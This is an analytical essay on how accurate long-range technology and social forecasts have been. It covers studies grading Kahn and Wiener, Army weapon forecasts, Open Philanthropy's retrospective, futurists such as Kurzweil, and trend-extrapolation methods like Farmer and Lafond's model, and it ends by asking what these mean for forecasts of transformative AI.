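According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts independently rated each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant that the forecast might still happen, a 4 that it was just wrong, and a 5 that it made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

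About 45% of the 1967 forecasts were accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright thinks this is because the technologies behind computers and communication were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and kept doing so.

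This rule is stricter than it looks. If seven experts rated a forecast 2 and the eighth rated it 3, the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. A correct but unremarkable forecast therefore passed only if every expert gave it a 2 or at least one gave it a 1. The rule must have hurt vague forecasts, such as the one about new techniques for keeping fit, on which the experts disagreed most.

Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been very overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which is ambiguous. But they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five. Those odds imply probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the first hundred innovations a probability above 83%.

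Someone who gave all hundred forecasts a 92% chance, and saw 45 come true, would have a Brier score of 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Answering 45% every time would have scored just under 0.25, so overconfidence explains most of the gap. The hit rate doesn't show whether Kahn and Wiener could tell likely innovations from unlikely ones. A better test would be whether a smaller share of their 25 "less likely" innovations came true.

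### Weapons for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reached a much more favourable result. Kott and Perconti took forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel, a magazine article and the findings of a US Army project. They left out statements that were too vague and removed caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". This gave them 81 statements.

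Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Each scientist graded only the subjects they knew, so each statement had four to ten graders. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

The average grade was 0.76, and 81% of the statements were at least half true. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% pointed to a direction of research that had made progress and was still active. That last measure is very lenient, because a forecast of a working weapon passes even if people are still trying to build it.

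Even 0.76 probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy. A statement counted as entirely true if, in 2020 or any earlier year, at least one technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in experimental use. One of the forecasts, from a book published in 2000, was that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield.

Kott and Perconti published their grades in 2018, two years before the target date. For most forecasts, grading early could only lower the score, since a missing technology might still have arrived by 2020. It could raise the score for forecasts that something would not exist, such as one that laser weapons would be unavailable on ground or air platforms.

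Kott and Perconti held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, and the graders were also Army employees. They had reasons to hope that long-term forecasts are a sound basis for research funding, though nothing in the paper suggests dishonest grading.

The differences between subjects are more informative than the average. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Lenient scoring alone wouldn't produce this pattern, which matches what Albright found with different experts, forecasts and rules. The pattern is mildly encouraging for forecasts about AI, but many of the successes were about computers and sensors becoming cheaper, smaller and better connected, and few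 were about machines that think.

A high hit rate also doesn't measure what the forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti didn't count important technologies that emerged but that no forecaster on their list had predicted, and they call this a more profound limitation than the subjective grading. Failing to foresee an enemy's new weapon is at least as bad for an army as expecting one that never comes.

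### From 769 forecasts to 435

Open Philanthropy commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts. The study covered forecasts about technology, population, energy, the economy, the environment and natural resources. Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents, partly for their analytical rigour, including *The Year 2000*, RAND's 1964 survey and reports by NASA and the United Nations. One turned out to contain only other people's forecasts, which left 16.

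Mullins and her team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and rejected eight as impossible to assess. They gave vague words fixed meanings, such as four to ten for "several" and more than 15% for "significant". They treated any forecast with a probability of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen, so a 65% forecast counted the same as a certain one.

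The team then searched for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, usually from at least two sources. They found it for 435 forecasts, or 57% of those they could assess. They lacked the time or information to check the rest, and the results might not hold for those forecasts, which may have been vaguer or about more obscure subjects.

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's span, on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 has a span of ten years, so the event had to occur between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to fall within it. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

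| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert sourcing (asking experts for their judgment) | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The remaining 15 forecasts used two other methods, with too few of each to say much.

Experts' last place in the table may reflect a single document rather than the method. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from the 1964 RAND report, which was the oldest in the study and had some of the loosest wording, so we can't separate the effect of asking experts from the effect of that report. The same problem applies to qualitative trends, where all 37 forecasts came from one NASA report.

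Success rates also varied widely among documents that used the same method. Among those that used quantitative trends, a NASA report had a success rate of 68%, a UN report on urban and rural population had 43%, and a UN report on agriculture had 20%. That 48-point gap is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), an earlier study that Mullins co-wrote, gives another reason to doubt that asking experts makes forecasts worse. Quantitative methods were again the most accurate about dates, but the experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point. In the 2018 data they were the least likely. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in the main analysis had come true, on time or not, compared with 52 of the 78 from quantitative trends. If asking experts had a consistent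 effect, it shouldn't have reversed between the two studies. The RAND report may have been unusual.

### One forecast under two rules

The RAND report predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". As Mullins points out, the bazooka fits that description, and soldiers had it by 1942, about 22 years before the forecast.

The forecast fails under Mullins's rule, which allows an error of up to 30% of a forecast's span. The span here is 20 years, so the weapon had to appear within six years of the predicted date, between 1978 and 1990. The forecast was 42 years too early. A forecast with exactly these dates is on Mullins's list of twelve outliers, which she left out of the statistical tests because their errors were so large.

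The same forecast passes under Kott and Perconti's rule with 1984 in place of 2020. The rule requires only that some advanced country had such a weapon by 1984, and several did.

Neither result is very satisfying, because predicting something that already exists takes no foresight. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood what the experts meant. But the two rules also disagree about sensible forecasts. Suppose someone in 1990 predicts a technology for 2020 and it arrives in 2005. Kott and Perconti would call the forecast entirely true, while Mullins would call it a failure because the technology arrived before the window of 2011 to 2029. The forecast might satisfy a research manager who wanted to know which projects would eventually work, but not a general who had planned on fifteen more years before the enemy had the technology.

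### Were the forecasts better than guessing?

Mullins concluded that every method was more accurate than an uninformed guess. That is odd, because she put the success rate of guessing at 21%, and the experts were right only 16% of the time.

The statistical test explains this. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, and rejected that assumption only if the evidence against it was strong. Otherwise, she treated it as confirmed. But a lack of strong evidence against an assumption doesn't confirm it, especially in a small sample. For example, one method passed with a single success in eight forecasts.

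The experts' result also depended on whether outliers were included. The main test left out three of their worst misses. A test in the appendix includes all 61 expert forecasts and counts nine successes instead of ten. If the experts were as good as guessing, there would be only about a 4% chance of a result this poor, so by the usual 5% standard they were worse than guessing.

The 21% itself rests on a model of guessing. Mullins imagined a guesser who picks a span at random, from 1 to 36 years, for an event that is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period. Under the 30% rule, a forecast $t$ years ahead has a window of $1 + 0.6t$ years, so the chance of a lucky hit is

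$$P(t) = \frac{1 + 0.6t}{59}$$

The average over all the spans is 21%. But the chance of a lucky hit rises with the span, because the window gets wider. A ten-year forecast gets a window of 7 years and a thirty-year forecast gets one of 19. If the spans within each group are evenly spread, the formula gives these figures:

| Span of forecast | Chance of a lucky hit | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
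| 10 years | 12% | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 17% | 34% |
| 21–36 years | 31% | 37% |

Mullins reported that forecasts did about equally well at every time horizon, but the longest ones kept up mainly because the scoring rule allowed them larger errors. On her own assumptions, the advantage over guessing falls from 22 percentage points for the shortest forecasts to 6 for the longest.

This helps explain why two studies from much the same team, using the same 30% rule for success, seem to give opposite answers about long-range forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, the 2013 study by Fye and colleagues found that success fell from 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones, which is worse than guessing by Mullins's figures.

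Part of the difference comes from the forecasts' time spans. Kott and Perconti, citing Fye and colleagues, report that one earlier study removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. About 60% of the forecasts in Mullins's tests were that long, and those had the widest windows. The 2013 study also covered only technology, whereas Mullins included population, where 41% of forecasts succeeded.

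These differences don't explain the whole gap. Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, and her forecasts for 11–20 years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, both far above 14%. The most likely remaining explanation is the choice of documents. Open Philanthropy had selected Mullins's documents for their rigour, and success rates varied a lot between documents.

Muehlhauser finds neither study's model of guessing convincing. A chance rate makes sense when a question comes with a fixed list of answers, as in Tetlock's tournaments, but these forecasts had no such list. One 1980 forecast, for example, was that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. Doing better than someone who picked a year at random shows very little, because that guesser would probably miss, while anyone who extended the line on a population chart would come close.

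For inventions that may never arrive, however, Mullins's model overstates how often guessing succeeds, because every event in the model happens at some point in the 59 years. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in her tests (56%) had come true by any date. It would be reasonable to give the guesser's events the same 56% chance of ever happening. The guess rate would then drop from 21% to about 12%, and even RAND's experts would beat it, which would reverse the finding.

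### Forecasts with fixed answers

A few long-range studies avoid this problem because every question had a clear yes or no answer. In one that Kott and Perconti describe, forecasters in 1981 predicted whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen over the next thirty years. They expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence of skill, provided the questions weren't easy.

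Tetlock's study of political experts is larger and better designed. The questions had prepared answers and looked 1 to 25 years ahead. One was whether a given state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within ten or twenty-five years. However, hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the main results in 2005, so "long-term" in that book mostly means three to five years.

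People often cite the book as showing that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found that accuracy fell towards chance, but by less than he had assumed from how people repeat the claim.

In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts of nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would seek or get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell faster on subjects where expertise hadn't helped with the shorter forecasts.

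So some expert knowledge can remain useful for decades. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, for which "no change" is usually a good forecast. Forecasts of new technology are mostly about events that have never happened, and knowing how rarely borders move does little to help predict them.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky wanted a test closer to forecasts of advanced AI, with forecasters who weren't famous for having been right. He chose the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned the research group Arb to grade them. Arb used only the writers' nonfiction and gathered about a third of it. It scored each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5.

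Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Its percentages exclude ambiguous predictions.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

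Some forecasts were impressively accurate. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

If the ambiguous predictions count as failures, the overall success rates fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Surprisingly, Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions in the table came true slightly more often than their predictions in general. This could be chance, as the numbers are small, or people grading decades later may not be very good at telling what was difficult at the time.

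The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. In 1986, Clarke wrote that by 2019 the descendants of factory robots would work as undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters, nuclear plant inspectors and companions, among other things. Arb scored this sentence as at least five predictions and marked four of them right.

Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned one using the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. In 1960, for example, Clarke wrote that surgeons would one day operate on patients a world away. Arb dated this prediction to 1997 and marked it wrong, noting that remote surgery was "rare and dodgy". A grader who accepted experimental use, as Kott and Perconti did, could well have marked it right given a slightly later date. Clarke also warned in 1986 that computers would learn to program computers and that thousands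 of programmers would have to retrain. This counts as wrong for 2019, though it would be much harder to mark it wrong today.

A small experiment gives some idea of how much the scores depend on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's o1 model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. It found ten of the fourteen predictions Arb had identified and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. The scale had only three grades, and Spicer had already adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's.

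### Four grades for Ray Kurzweil

The futurist Ray Kurzweil is a useful case because several people have graded his predictions. He has claimed to be 86% accurate.

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 86% right |
| Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong | Made in 1999 about 2009 | About half right |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 statements made in 1999 about 2019 | 52% false; wrong outnumbered right by almost three to one |
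| Dan Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% right |

The 86% includes 115 predictions graded correct and 12 graded "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. An article repeating the 86% claim cited a Wikipedia list of predictions. Luu, who writes about technology, graded that list and got 7%. The gap is too large to come from a few borderline cases, so the graders must have had quite different standards for a correct prediction.

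Armstrong's results on Kurzweil's predictions are probably the most trustworthy, since Armstrong took them from a single book and used outside assessors. *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that the predictions weren't yes-or-no questions, so even 30% accuracy would be much better than chance. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

The longer forecasts did much worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong wondered beforehand whether the extra decade would let underlying trends outweigh short-term noise or just create more ways to go wrong. The results fit the second possibility better. Armstrong still suspected that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have been a lot worse than Kurzweil's, but nobody had collected any to compare.

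Kurzweil's record complicates Albright's advice to look for sustained trends in capability and cost, because Kurzweil relied on such trends more than almost anyone. Luu attributes his errors to rounding the trends up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year every year within ten years. The actual increase was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide increase came from poorer countries catching up, so it is weak evidence of how long people can live.

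### Is the record of futurists fine or terrible?

Karnofsky and Luu both published assessments in 2022 and reached opposite conclusions. Karnofsky thinks the record looks "fine". To him, Asimov seems impressive, Clarke solid, Heinlein bad, and even Kurzweil somewhere between mediocre and fine. He notes that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish mainly because they were overconfident. On this view, Kahn and Wiener, who got 45% right, could say something useful about the year 2000 but overestimated how much they knew.

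Luu reviewed the predictions of the well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia and found that all of them had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, and Patrick Dixon, the best of those with enough clear predictions to score, got 10%. Several others were too vague to grade. Luu thinks they failed because they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or the power of computers, to subjects they knew only superficially. They also didn't study their past mistakes.

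Luu also describes people who did better and knew their subjects deeply, including the programmer Steve Yegge, whose accuracy was 50%, and the early leaders of Microsoft. But Luu picked them from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. People tend to remember forecasters who turned out to be right, which is the problem Karnofsky was trying to avoid. His choice of the Big Three may not be entirely free of it, since writers whose science fiction aged badly would have been less likely to be counted among them.

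Luu gave the highest score, 100%, to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made rash ones. A hit rate means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were, so Caplan's score doesn't show that he knows the most about the future. Neither Karnofsky nor Luu has a good measure of difficulty. Karnofsky says that there is no clear benchmark and that readers have to judge the predictions for themselves.

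Karnofsky and Luu are also asking somewhat different questions. Karnofsky asks whether long-range predictions are so unreliable that people should ignore forecasts of transformative AI. Even a hit rate of 30–50% on non-obvious predictions is enough to answer no. Luu asks which forecasting methods deserve trust, and a method doesn't deserve it if half of its confident predictions are wrong.

Karnofsky's answer to his own question seems right, but he also expects forecasts of transformative AI to be more reliable than the Big Three's, because they draw on surveys of researchers, thousands of hours of analysis and training in calibration. That is plausible, but the older record offers little support for it. Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, and about 45% of its listed predictions came true, compared with 44% of those Asimov made in magazine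 articles and interviews. This doesn't show that effort is useless, since the lists may have differed in difficulty and Kahn and Wiener had no calibration training, but it is a reason not to assume a large benefit from effort alone.

A hit rate of 45% on the whole collection also doesn't mean that a prediction of transformative AI has a 45% chance of coming true. The Big Three's successes include predictions about phones, satellites and unmanned spacecraft, and a prediction of transformative AI is far more ambitious than most of these.

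Luu's approach is more useful here because it looks at how forecasters respond when they are wrong. Kurzweil's 2001 essay implied that by 2011 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he was giving 2029 as the date. Over those 15 years, the predicted date had moved back by 18 years, and he was still using the same method.

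## Does a forecast beat a simple extrapolation?

Neither Karnofsky nor Luu had a benchmark for how hard the futurists' predictions were to get right. An evaluator can use the past trend as the baseline for a quantity with a measured history, such as the price of a solar panel.

### Building and testing the baseline

Before relying on an extended trend line, we need to know how accurate such lines usually are. Backtesting answers this without a twenty-year wait:

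1. Choose a past year and hide all the data after it.
2. Fit the rule to the data from before that year.
3. Forecast the hidden years.
4. Measure the error, usually as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the actual value, so that a forecast of double the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half.
5. Repeat from every other possible starting year, and then for other technologies.

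Testing a formula on hidden data is important because a formula can fit the past well and still forecast badly. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. One formula, which combined the effects of time and production, fitted the known data well, but its errors on the hidden data were so large and erratic that the paper dropped it from the comparison.

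The best forecasts came from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalized Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so accuracy depends much more on the technology than on the formula. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better. The two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is little reason for extra confidence.

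The laws perform alike because cumulative production has usually grown exponentially, which turns a fixed fall in cost per doubling of production into a fixed fall per year. Their predictions diverge when that growth slows. Suppose cumulative production has been growing by 44% a year while cost fell by 10% a year, or about 18% per doubling. If production growth then drops to 10% a year, Moore's law still predicts a 10% annual fall in cost, but Wright's law predicts less than 3%. After twenty years, cost would be at 12% of its starting level under Moore's law and 58% under Wright's. We couldn't tell from a backtest on the earlier years which to expect.

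### The Farmer and Lafond model

A forecaster also needs to know how far from the line the outcome is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for a version of Moore's law with random shocks. Let $y_k$ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $k$. Each year it changes by a steady drift $\mu$ plus a shock $n$, which has variance $s^2$:

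$$y_{k+1} = y_k + \mu + n_{k+1}$$

This is a random walk with drift, in which shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises the price this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price rather than returning to the old trend line.

The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last $m$ yearly changes. The values in between cancel out, so this average is the latest value minus the value $m$ years earlier, divided by $m$. The forecast for $t$ years ahead is the latest value plus $t$ times the estimated drift.

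The forecast can go wrong because of future shocks or because the estimated drift is wrong. There will be $t$ more shocks, with a total variance of $s^2t$. The drift estimate contains the average of $m$ past shocks, so its variance is $s^2/m$. Multiplying the drift by $t$ multiplies that variance by $t^2$. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two variances add up:

$$\text{error variance} = s^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

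When a forecast covers a longer period than the historical record, uncertainty about the trend accounts for most of the forecast's variance. With six yearly changes and a ten-year forecast, it accounts for over 60%. More frequent measurements don't reduce this uncertainty, because only the first and last values affect the estimated drift. This is a problem for forecasts based on AI time horizons, because the record starts in 2019.

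The forecaster usually has to estimate $s^2$ from the same few years, which multiplies the expected squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$. With five past changes ($m = 5$), the expected squared error doubles.

### Did the predicted errors match the real ones?

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For the other 53, they used six years of data at a time to forecast up to 20 years ahead from every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise to compare errors across technologies as different as transistors and beer.

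Errors grew with the forecasting horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One likely reason is that shocks persist, so one unusually good year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond therefore added 63% of each year's shock to the next year's change. The predicted errors then matched the actual ones closely at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years.

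The match is less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose 63% to make the errors fit. Averaging estimates from the individual technologies gave only about 25%, which was too low to explain the errors. But that one value had to work for all twenty horizons, and it could easily have failed. The thousands of forecasts also overlap heavily, so they contain much less independent evidence than the same number of separate forecasts would. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this overlap by running the same test on simulated data.

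### How the range widens

The paper's example is solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The price record contained 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 (a fall of about 10% a year) and a noise level $s$ of 0.15.

For 2023, ten years ahead, the median forecast is $0.82 × exp(−1), or $0.30. The plain formula gives an error variance of 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side on the logarithmic scale, so its limits are $0.30 divided by 2.9 and $0.30 multiplied by 2.9. Allowing for runs of shocks raises that factor to 4.2.

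| Year | Median | 95% range, plain formula | 95% range, allowing for runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.00 | $0.55–1.00 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.25–1.01 | $0.20–1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.10–0.87 | $0.07–1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.03–0.67 | $0.02–1.13 |

By 2030 the top of the wider range is more than fifty times the bottom. The chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5%, compared with about 1% under the plain formula.

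An expert who gave a range of $0.10 to $0.20 for 2030 would be claiming to know far more than can be inferred from past prices. Knowledge of a new manufacturing process, for instance, might justify that range, but the expert should be able to explain why. To show skill, experts would have to give ranges narrower than the baseline's for many technologies, and those ranges would have to contain the outcome as often as the experts claimed.

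Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. On average, $s$ was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the size of the yearly drift, so a technology with a drift of −0.5 would have an $s$ of about 0.4. If AI is similar, a baseline forecast that accounts for this noise will have a very wide range.

### Experts and models on energy costs

In 2021 Jing Meng, Rupert Way and two colleagues published *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* in the journal PNAS. It covers six energy technologies for which researchers had already asked experts to forecast costs: nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar modules and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that makes hydrogen from water). Meng and colleagues generated forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws, starting from various past years, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs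 in 2019.

The models did better than the experts. Their 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often. Their medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* from CMCC, a research institute that took part. But no forecast looked more than ten years ahead, and Meng and colleagues warn that six technologies are too few to show that models generally beat experts.

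The experts' ranges seem to have been too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident. In Meng and colleagues' comparison of forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were again mostly narrower than the models'.

Experts and models both underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, both median forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 cost. Meng and colleagues think new policies and social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the five misses partly share a cause and shouldn't count as five separate pieces of evidence.

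Experts may also have had a social reason for caution. One researcher told Quartz that experts risk being laughed at if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that fast.

The other evidence doesn't support correcting for this by shifting every technology forecast towards faster progress. In Farmer and Lafond's backtests, progress was slightly slower than extrapolated at horizons beyond 11 years, though there was little data for those horizons. They also mention that, for decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

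Elaborate models can do much worse than a simple extrapolation. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) collected 2,905 projections from large models of energy and the economy for the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. On average the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which over ten years brings them to 20% of their starting level, while the average projection would leave them at 77%. Extending the 10% yearly fall in module prices would have given 35%, which is still too high but much closer.

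These projections were conditional on scenarios, so some could have missed because their conditions didn't hold, but wrong assumptions in the models also contributed. Many modellers had set "floor costs" below which they assumed solar could never fall, and actual costs repeatedly went below them.

### What the wider literature tested

Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, systematically reviewed research on trend extrapolation. They started with 5,498 search results, read 327 articles in full and kept 25. To qualify, a study had to describe its methods and data clearly and test its forecasts on held-out data.

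Growth curves, mostly S-shaped, made up 39% of the methods in these studies. Machine learning made up 26%, though nearly half of that was linear regression, and time-series methods such as Farmer and Lafond's made up 25%. No method performed best overall.

Several of the studies found that a new model beat the older ones, but the researchers testing the model had usually invented it. They could choose the data and the models to compare it with, and they may have been less likely to publish the result if their model lost. The tests also covered short periods. One study fitted curves to four years of data on the efficiency of light-emitting diodes and tested them on the next four, and another held back only the last 15 months of its data for testing. Eight of the 25 studies forecast the number of patents or scientific papers, which measures how active a field is more than how good its technology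 is. These studies are therefore little help in choosing a method to forecast 2050.

### Which trends get tested

The good results for extrapolation come from a favorable selection of technologies. Farmer and Lafond chose which 13 technologies to drop by looking at their complete records, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose costs had risen. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals. Way and colleagues note that the costs of most technologies stay roughly constant after inflation, so someone who extrapolates only steep declines is studying an unusual group. If a forecaster picks a technology because it has improved quickly in recent years, some of that improvement was probably luck, which would make the estimated trend too steep.

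Trends also change. The cost of launching things into space has fallen faster since about 2010, according to *From Sputnik to Starship*. Its central forecast assumes that the amount of cargo reaching orbit will keep growing at its average rate since 2010, which brings the cost per kilogram down from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. Starting the trend in 2010 assumes that the faster pace will last. Backtested error ranges allow for the kinds of changes that occurred in past data, but not for a kind that has never happened, such as AI taking over most AI research.

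New technologies have no cost record to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that doesn't need one. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customizing it needs, which they can judge better than future costs. Researchers then apply the rates of improvement of older technologies with similar ratings. In a check on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. But all three were established enough to have a cost record, and a new technology may never become that established.

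The borrowed rate alone doesn't determine the forecast either. *The structure of technological learning* shows that the same rate of improvement leads to quite different electrolyser costs depending on whether experience in one region or with one design also benefits the others.

### When the trend is a stand-in

Transformative AI has no past record, so forecasters extrapolate other measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts AI systems on a common scale of capability and finds that the best ones have gained about 0.55 units a year. Extending this trend for three years, to October 2028, gives a rise of 1.65 units. The gain can be converted to a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can do, measured by how long the task takes a person. By the paper's conversion, each year's gain multiplies time horizons by about 7.6, so three years would multiply them by about 440.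 A time horizon of one hour would grow to about eleven weeks of work.

Even if that forecast is right, it is about performance on tests, and there is no long record for backtesting predictions of economic change from test scores. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters can be more confident when several independent trends, such as computing power, benchmark scores and time horizons, support the same forecast. But these trends aren't very independent, because the same investment drives all of them, and they could all slow together if it fell sharply.

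Solar power shows that falling costs can be a misleading proxy for adoption. Alongside their cost forecasts, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They cautioned that production was more likely than cost to depart from its trend, and they gave no error range for this projection. Solar costs kept falling quickly, but solar still supplies far less than 20% of the world's energy.

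### When an industry adopts the forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on the most advanced chips had doubled about every year since 1959. As Tsai and colleagues recount, he expected similar progress for at least another decade. Today people usually quote Moore's law as a doubling every two years. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32, so anyone who says Moore's law came true should specify the rate.

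The chip industry went on to use Moore's law to plan its research and development, according to *The real cost of sequencing*. A plan like this can help make a forecast come true. Equipment makers know when the next generation of chips is due, and a chipmaker that expects its rivals to be on time is under pressure to be on time too. If progress gets harder, companies may spend more to stay on schedule. The cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years, a rule of thumb known as Rock's law.

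This makes the success of Moore's law weaker evidence that technology improves at a steady rate by itself. The curve stayed smooth partly because companies spent more and more to maintain it. To extend the curve, a forecaster has to predict whether that spending will continue and whether engineers will keep finding new techniques as old ones reach their limits.

The target can't fully explain the trend, since companies miss many targets and this one had to be physically possible. Technologies can also improve exponentially without a famous target. Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential improvement in many technologies, including beer production, though mostly at a much slower pace. The industry's planning may therefore explain the speed and regularity of progress in chips better than it explains the exponential shape.

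Changes in research spending are a partial test of why a trend slowed. If progress slows soon after companies cut their research budgets, the trend probably depended on their effort, but a technical limit is more likely if budgets were still growing. The same test would be useful for AI, where companies buy computing power partly because they expect past trends to continue.

Pessimistic forecasts can also influence their own outcomes. Way and colleagues argue that overestimating the future cost of renewable energy leads to too little investment in it. Lower investment means less production, which under Wright's law means slower cost reductions, so the forecast could look accurate because people believed it.

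## Does near-term accuracy show whom to trust about the distant future?

When there is no trend to extend, an evaluator can judge the forecasters instead. Nobody can yet score a prediction about 2100, but many people who make such predictions also answer questions that resolve within a year or two. The evaluator can score those answers and give more weight to the most accurate people's forecasts on the distant questions.

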